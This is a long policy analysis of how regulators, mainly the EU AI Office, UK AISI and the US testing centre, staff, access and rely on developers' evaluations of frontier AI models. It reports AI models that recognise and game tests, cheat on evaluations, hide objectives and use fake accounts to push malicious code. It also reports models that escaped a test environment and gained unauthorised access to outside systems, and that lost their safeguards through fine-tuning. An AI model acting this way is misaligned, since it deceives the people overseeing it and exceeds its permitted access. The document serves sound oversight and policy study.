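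The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Christoph reports that it reached this number by comparing the Office's projected staffing and budget with the enforcement demands it would face, and finding them inadequate. An open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in September 2026, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. The letter adds political support for the number but isn't a separate estimate. Reaching 160 would mean more than quadrupling the 36 people in the safety unit, or a little more than doubling the 71 in both units.

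A rough check of both figures applies the worked example's assumptions (each technical employee has 26.4 weeks a year for reviews, and each model needs four person-weeks of follow-up a year) to Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 2028, and adds about 35 lawyers and case handlers.

| Case for 2028 | New models | Models to follow up | Person-weeks per new review | Technical staff needed | With 35 lawyers and case handlers |
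|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 48 | 165 | 24 | 69 | 104 |
| Median forecast, deeper reviews | 48 | 165 | 48 | 112 | 147 |
| High forecast | 105 | 306 | 24 | 142 | 177 |

The first row, for instance, is 48 × 24 + 165 × 4 = 1,812 person-weeks, and dividing by 26.4 gives 69 people. On these assumptions, Pour Demain's 160 is about what thorough reviews would take, and Voss's 200 would be reasonable if the number of models is near the top of the forecast or if the units also take on work from the Omnibus. The roughly 111 people expected in 2027 would be just enough for the first row, and only if nearly all the new posts in the safety unit went to technical specialists.

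The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The work would shrink if developers withdrew many models or kept them out of the EU. But UK AISI handled only about 15 models a year with a staff that had grown to around 250. Much of that staff does research, but its record still gives little reason to think that 69 people could review 48 models a year and monitor 165.

Christoph notes that the Commission's team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience from competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has less outside expertise to draw on, since Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own unit.

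The Commission has not said how many reviewers are enough to supervise the most capable models. The closest it has come is Virkkunen's parliamentary reply of June 2026. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Virkkunen replied with the headcount and the staff's technical backgrounds, and added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission. She also said that from August developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The power to compel answers saves staff time, but it doesn't show that 40 people can evaluate what developers provide. The Commission's request for 53 more posts under the Omnibus suggests it accepts that new duties require more staff.

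In the autumn of 2026, Voss still said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's summary of a Politico report. Uuk also reports that The New York Times found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

### Congress and the $20 million ceiling

In the US, the debate in 2026 was mostly about money. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the American testing centre into law for the first time and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and it could provide less. For fiscal 2026 it had appropriated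 up to $10 million.

Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The cap matters as much as the budget if what the centre lacks is engineers and biologists.

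Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House procedural rule that bars a bill from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. For the centre, that ceiling was $20 million. Transformer's two unnamed sources say the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call describes Obernolte offering his and then withdrawing it. Roll Call covered the session, so its account of what happened there is probably more reliable. In both accounts, the science committee never voted on more than $20 million, and it could not have raised the ceiling by itself.

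The $100 million figure also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found the override too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress and led its sponsors to pursue parts of it as separate bills. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company whose models the centre tests.

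At UK AISI's cost per employee, $20 million would pay for about 60 people and $100 million for about 300. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the smaller sum to let the centre do what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would also give the centre permanence, which might help it recruit after losing staff and two directors in 2026. By contrast, the Technology Modernization Fund money is a two-year loan, and when it runs out the centre falls back to $10 million a year unless Congress has acted. In November, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million.

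## What access to a flagged model does a reviewer need?

Extra staff and money help a reviewing agency only if it can examine models closely. A reviewer who can only query a model learns much less than one who can retrain it, look inside it or talk to the people who built it. UK AISI and CAISI get whatever access developers agree to give them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access, up to the level a developer gives its own employees.

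### From the public interface to the staff

Researchers usually separate black-box access, in which testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out, from white-box access, in which they can also inspect and change its internal workings. In early 2024, when most outside audits of leading models were black-box, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also have white-box access and "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. These categories cover several different levels of access, which are easiest to compare on a single question, such as whether a flagged model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

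A reviewer who uses the public interface has the same access as any customer. If the model refuses every question about dangerous pathogens, the reviewer can disguise the questions and try again, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could produce the answer. The developer may also run separate filters that block harmful answers before they reach the reviewer, or allow too few questions for large tests.

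A version without safeguards answers the questions that the public version refuses, so the reviewer can measure what the model can do. Comparing the two versions shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can show that a model got a laboratory question wrong because it misread it, or that it recognised the exercise as a test and held back. Testers can also spot cheating much more easily in a record of each step than in a final answer. Cheating left METR without a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. But written reasoning isn't a complete account of how a model reaches its answer, so an innocent-looking transcript is only weak reassurance. Logs of the developer's own use of the model can reveal incidents that an outside test might never reproduce, such as the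 OpenAI models' escape from their test environment.

Fine-tuning a model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and it shows whether a determined customer could remove the safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, after which the model complied with nearly any harmful request. That model is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that a model's behaviour before modification may reveal little about its behaviour afterwards. The test matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't stop users from fine-tuning them in the same way.

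A reviewer that has the weights can run the model on its own computers and confirm that it tested the model the developer released. It can also record the numbers that pass through the network as the model answers, and use them to find inputs that defeat the safeguards far faster than by trial and error. But holding the weights is a serious security risk, since anyone who steals the reviewer's copy has the whole model. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues suggested that the developer keep the weights on its own machines and let auditors run white-box methods there.

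Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. A reviewer could use them to check whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data, whether questions from a biology test had leaked into it, and whether the developer's estimate of training compute is accurate. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams is a small sample, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell which mattered more.

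Employees know things that may never be written down. They may know that the biology test got two days of work and that the person who ran it thought a better setup would have raised the score, or that managers dropped a test that was going badly. A reviewer can also learn from interviews which records to ask for. Employees may choose their words carefully when their employer is listening, so the reviewer should check what they say against the documents.

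A reviewer doesn't need every kind of access for every model. If a version without safeguards still does badly on the pathogen tests after serious fine-tuning, the reviewer may need no further access to judge that risk. For an agency with few staff, versions without safeguards and the model's full reasoning probably give the most information per hour of work. Weights give little unless the agency employs people who can study a network's internals. Access to those internals matters more when reviewers worry that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

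### The AI Office's powers, step by step

If the AI Office still had doubts about the hypothetical model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP after informal dialogue with the developer, its first formal step would normally be to request information.

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act already requires it to draw up, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they supply. The Commission has used this power since late August 2026. Christoph notes that companies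 that haven't signed the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, can expect more requests than those that have.

An information request can reach training records and internal test results, but the reviewer is still reading what the developer chose to write down. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so for either of two reasons:

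- It wants to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

The Office must find the paperwork insufficient before it can test a model for compliance. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without that finding, and the words "in particular" suggest that it needn't wait for an alert. In both cases the Commission can request access through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

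*Article 93* covers what the Commission can ask the developer to do about the results, and its wording makes access more important. The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that list omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. It may also request measures to reduce a risk where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. On a literal reading, then, the AI Office has to test the model before the Commission can call for stronger biology safeguards, unless the developer offers them.

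The Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 sets no condition for this beyond the general one that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Commission therefore seems to need less groundwork to request a recall than to request a better filter. A court would probably ask how the Commission could judge a recall necessary without having tested the model.

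The AI Office can try another structured dialogue before the Commission requests any measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can resolve an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

*Article 101* backs all of these powers with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or, for companies with turnover below €500 million, up to €15 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the underlying rules, so a developer has little to gain by refusing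 access to hide a breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How deep the access goes

Article 92 mentions source code but doesn't settle how far "appropriate technical means" extend. The Commission gave a fuller answer in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

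A decision requesting access has to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, so a developer can't satisfy it with a connection too slow for large tests. The access may include:

- APIs and internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system during an interaction.

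A reviewer's access may go as far as "all levels of access granted to employees". Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

This list includes neither fine-tuning nor a version without safeguards. But at most large developers some employees have access to both, so the employee standard ought to cover them. The gap is clearer for interviews, because nothing in Articles 91 and 92 or the regulation gives the Commission an express power to question a developer's staff. The closest substitute is a structured dialogue under Article 92, in which the AI Office can ask about internal testing, safeguards and procedures, but the company presumably decides who answers.

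The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions would learn what the Commission suspects, and might train the next version to pass them.

Under the regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The order can keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. Because it needs that finding, the Commission couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had met all its duties. The regulation sets no limit on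 how long an interim measure may last.

### What industry objected to

The law firm CMS reported in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that the public could comment on the Commission's draft regulation from 12 March to 9 April. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, saying that it gave "much-needed legal certainty". CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft endangered the security of models and gave developers too little chance to defend themselves.

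| What CCIA Europe wanted | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases, instead of a 14-day minimum | A minimum of 21 days, which the Commission may extend on a reasoned request |
| Waivers of the 50-page limit on that answer | The limit stays, but annexes that only supply evidence don't count |
| More than a week to object when the Commission plans to disclose confidential material | One week |
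| API access first, with deeper access only as a last resort | Access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", up to employee level |
| No power to switch off logging | The power stays, to the extent necessary |
| A formal way to object to an outside expert | Developers may submit reasoned observations |
| Consultation on how to share live data | The Commission may invite the developer to propose methods |
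| No interim measures | Interim measures stay |

The developers' gains were mostly procedural. Some of the complaints that failed were weak. For example, 50 pages hold nearly 40,000 words at the permitted 4,700 characters a page. CCIA Europe also exaggerated when it claimed that the draft gave the Commission "unlimited" access, since Article 92 itself allows access to source code and the Commission must give reasons for each request.

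The security objections are more serious, because an agency that collected the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for theft. CCIA Europe asked for a strong cybersecurity provision, modelled on EU data protection law, that covered both the Commission and its experts. Under the final text, the Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and experts must commit to maintaining appropriate security. The regulation has no comparably specific rule for the Commission's own systems, although the AI Act already requires the authorities to have adequate cybersecurity.

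CCIA Europe also had a point about logs. Companies use them to detect intruders, and the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect those models. CCIA Europe proposed running evaluations in a controlled environment with logging left on. The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room for a similar arrangement, such as a log that records who connected and when but not what they asked.

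CCIA Europe's best argument was probably its objection to interim measures. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and the AI Act authorised the Commission to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. It is doubtful that this includes a new power to keep a model off the market before proceedings begin. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to ask a developer to restrict a model, so the regulation merely lets it act sooner. Judging by the description of the draft in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the interim measures clause survived almost unchanged. A developer ordered to keep a model off the market would have good reason to challenge the Commission's power in court.

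CCIA Europe wanted developers at least to have the right to be heard before an interim measure, as companies do under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. The final clause doesn't mention this right, but a recital of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 94*, says model developers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation where they need them. This may help less than it seems, because Article 18 lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent, and interim measures are by definition urgent.

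### Access by agreement

UK AISI has none of these powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but note that it depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute hasn't asked for such powers either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not want to "mandate requirements for frontier developers" and offers to help the industry develop standards.

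The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) also works by agreement. The Commerce Department has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research.

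Voluntary access gives developers free testing by government specialists, so they have a reason to share unreleased models and explain how they work. It also means nobody has to draft a decision that will survive a court challenge. But the developer sets the terms, including which version the testers see and for how long. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and no legal power to require more. The Commission can set the conditions itself and fine a developer that doesn't meet them, though it has to justify each request.

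In September 2026, UK AISI lost some of its access because of a decision in Washington. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

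The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it believed it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, as the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg.

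The Trump administration soon reversed its position. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the British government confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. But he also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

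The episode lasted only a few weeks, but the UK could do nothing except lobby. The AI Office would be in a stronger position, because a developer that refused it access would risk a fine. But if Washington made the same request about the EU, the developer would have to refuse one of them, and the AI Office might still not get the model in time.

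## How far can a regulator rely on the developer's own tests?

The AI Office can now demand the access a developer gives its own employees, but a safety unit of about 40 people can't test every flagged model from scratch. Most of its evidence will be developer-supplied evaluations, meaning tests that the developer designed, ran or reported. The developer has worked with the model for months before any outsider sees it, has the records of tests that went badly, and can ask the people who ran them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges this gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands, and says it aims to close it.

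### How true results can mislead

A developer chooses which tests to run and which results to pass on. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 30 per cent, a single run of the test typically lands within 5 points of that, and the developer has promised extra safeguards above 25 per cent. A single run will exceed 25 per cent about five times in six. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 24 per cent, so a real result can make the model seem to need no extra safeguards.

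Meta did something similar for commercial reasons on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta also advertised the high ranking of a variant that was different from the one it let people download. Nobody was hiding a danger, but a regulator could receive a safety result for the wrong version in the same way. This can also happen innocently. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and serious tests take weeks, so a developer in a hurry will test a copy saved partway through training and assume the results carry over.

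A developer can also describe an accurate result in flattering words. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

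A developer also has little reason to try its hardest to bring out a dangerous capability, because a high score may require it to add safeguards or delay a release. Outsiders who do try may not have tests hard enough to find a model's limits. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find the upper limit of its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR judged the model to be roughly on the existing trend, partly because a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported that conclusion.

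Developers also run out of useful tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Developers then turn to softer evidence, such as surveys of their own staff.

METR (2026) examined one of these surveys in its review of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including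 METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A regulator deciding before release would not have had this later evidence.

A regulator can read developers' reports more easily than it can check them. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, most of them new, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If 30 developers each sent a report that long, one person reading 20 pages an hour could finish them in seven working weeks. Checking whether the claims are true takes much longer, and the underlying records are too large for people to read. In one search of its own records, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of model activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A regulator that copied this method might end up relying on a developer's model to check that same model.

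### Models that notice the test

A thorough and honest test can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts of both tests and ordinary use and asked them which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92.

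OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that recognising a test can change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned being tested more often, and the model took fewer covert actions when it identified the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

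The same question divided UK AISI, a government tester, and Anthropic, a developer, in 2026. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the tests, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If the second explanation is right, the newer models' good results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

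Moving the tests from the developer to the regulator doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests, since a model can recognise a government's test too. The developer is better placed to detect the problem, because it can compare test results with logs of ordinary use and look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. So regulators may come to need more of the developer's evidence while having more reason to doubt it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that test awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour.

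### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gave METR another chance to see how far a skilled outsider can get with a developer's evidence. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For example, an agent writing a company's security software might secretly leave a hole in it.

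Anthropic defended the rating with eight claims, most of which concern barriers between a misaligned model and a catastrophe. One barrier is a lack of ability, as the company considered it unlikely that its models were hiding strong capabilities from testers. Another is a lack of motive, as it considered it very unlikely that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour had gone unnoticed. It rated the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations as low. A model with both the ability and the motive would still have to get past Anthropic's monitoring and restrictions. The company thought these were likely to stop most harm from misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to stop a model that was misaligned throughout.

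The claim about motive combines four kinds of evidence:

- experience with earlier models;
- experiments with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment;
- an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question;
- an assessment of the models' behaviour.

Anthropic concluded only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each of the four lines of evidence, and reached "very unlikely" by combining them. That step works only if the four are fairly independent. A model that recognises tests could undermine at least two of them, because earlier models' good record also comes partly from tests. Anthropic acknowledged, as one limit of its case, that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

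For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report, without employee-level access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more information for two earlier reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic could veto or redact any part of that October review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented. For the March review, METR (2026) had an unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

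METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, probably because it can test capabilities itself and compare them with a long trend, but has to rely on Anthropic for evidence about monitoring and training. A regulator that accepts a model because it can't yet do much harm will need another argument for a more capable successor.

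METR was severe about the evidence itself, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This second criticism is more damaging. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of high risk is 10 per cent, and that a company's methods give a result of "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only to about 7.6 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask what result a method would have given if the model had been dangerous.

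The internal version also contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, the report admitted failures that a company bent on hiding them would have left out. Those Mowshowitz picked out include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

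Redactions became a larger problem in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study based on much deeper access. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can read it in confidence.

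### Two accounts of why regulators depend on firms

Scholars described how regulators can come to serve an industry without bribes or political pressure long before anyone regulated AI models. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the American law professor Wendy Wagner, describes one version, information capture, which she defines as the excessive use of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. American agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency has ignored a serious objection. Companies therefore have good reason to submit as many comments as they can, in as much technical detail as possible, and the law doesn't limit how much they submit. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out, so the agency ends up arguing mostly with the firms it regulates.

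In political scientist Nolan McCarty's model, presented in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), the regulated firm knows how a policy will work out, and the regulator can learn this only with difficulty. As the industry becomes more complex, the regulator depends more on the firm's knowledge and policy moves closer to what the firm wants.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one it wants. If it acts without understanding the industry, it typically misses by 3 and loses 9. If it follows the firm's advice, it gets the firm's preferred outcome, which is 2 away from its own, and loses 4. If learning the truth for itself would take effort equivalent to a loss of 5, its best choice is to follow the firm. The policy then favours the firm even though no official has done anything improper.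 Greater complexity increases both the loss from acting uninformed and the effort of independent research, so the firm can push for an outcome further from the one the regulator wants before the regulator stops following its advice.

Wagner's account fits AI supervision only in part. It depends on open rulemaking, where rivals and campaigners can comment and lawsuits follow. When the AI Office reviews a model, the developer sends most of its evidence in confidence, so campaigners have little chance to follow the argument. The flood of information isn't evident either. METR complained that Anthropic's evidence was too thin, and nothing in its reviews suggests that Anthropic tried to overwhelm it with documents. Wagner's mechanism is more likely to appear when the Commission tries to fine a developer, because the company then has a strong reason to contest each detail. The 50-page limit on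 a developer's reply to preliminary findings is the kind of filter that Wagner thought American law lacked.

McCarty's model fits better. METR relied on Anthropic's evidence where its own tests fell short, much as the model predicts. But the model assumes that the firm knows the truth, and AI developers sometimes don't. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier.

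Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another oversight. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and in July it disclosed three in which the model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

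A regulator has less reason to follow a developer's advice when the developer's own understanding is poor. If that understanding is typically off by 2, following the advice gives the regulator a loss of 4 from the difference in aims and another 4 from the error, 8 in all. Independent research at a cost of 5 is then the better choice. Asking for records can also lead a developer to discover more, as when a request from METR led Anthropic to find something that its own search had missed.

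### What developers send to Brussels

The EU's main source of developer evidence is the code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

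Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company identifies risks, when it considers them acceptable and what safeguards it will apply. A Model Report, normally due before the model goes on the EU market, applies that framework to one model, with the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking it can release the model.

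The Code partly addresses several of the problems above. Developers commit to seriously trying to bring out a model's capabilities and to reducing the risk that it deceives its testers. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples let a reader see whether the model failed a task or only misread it, but they don't cover tests that the company chose not to run.

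The framework must also name who is responsible for risk inside the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the Commission department that includes the AI Office, explains that developers have to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, computing and information. The regulator then knows whom to ask when a result looks odd, but the company's management still controls the budget of the people doing the checking.

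On 24 August 2026, the AI Office supplemented these documents with its first formal requests, sent to more than 30 developers. The Commission told Euractiv that it wanted information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish commentary from TIC's en la Web, describes two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had skipped informal talks with the Office or had not published the required summary of their training data.

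Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU, infers from the letters that the Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models fall into the regulated classes, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer further questions about their extra duties.

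The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which echoes EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. The AI Act also allows fines for not answering. The requests seem to have been a broad check on paperwork and compliance, which suits a small office dealing with 30 companies but is less useful for finding out whether any one company's tests were sound.

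### What Brussels knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which shows how much a regulator can miss between submissions.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's team notices unusual communications during testing but lets training continue |
| Late July | OpenAI confirms the intrusion |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
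| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |
| November | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents |

The May entry comes from safety experts cited in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The November entry comes from Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

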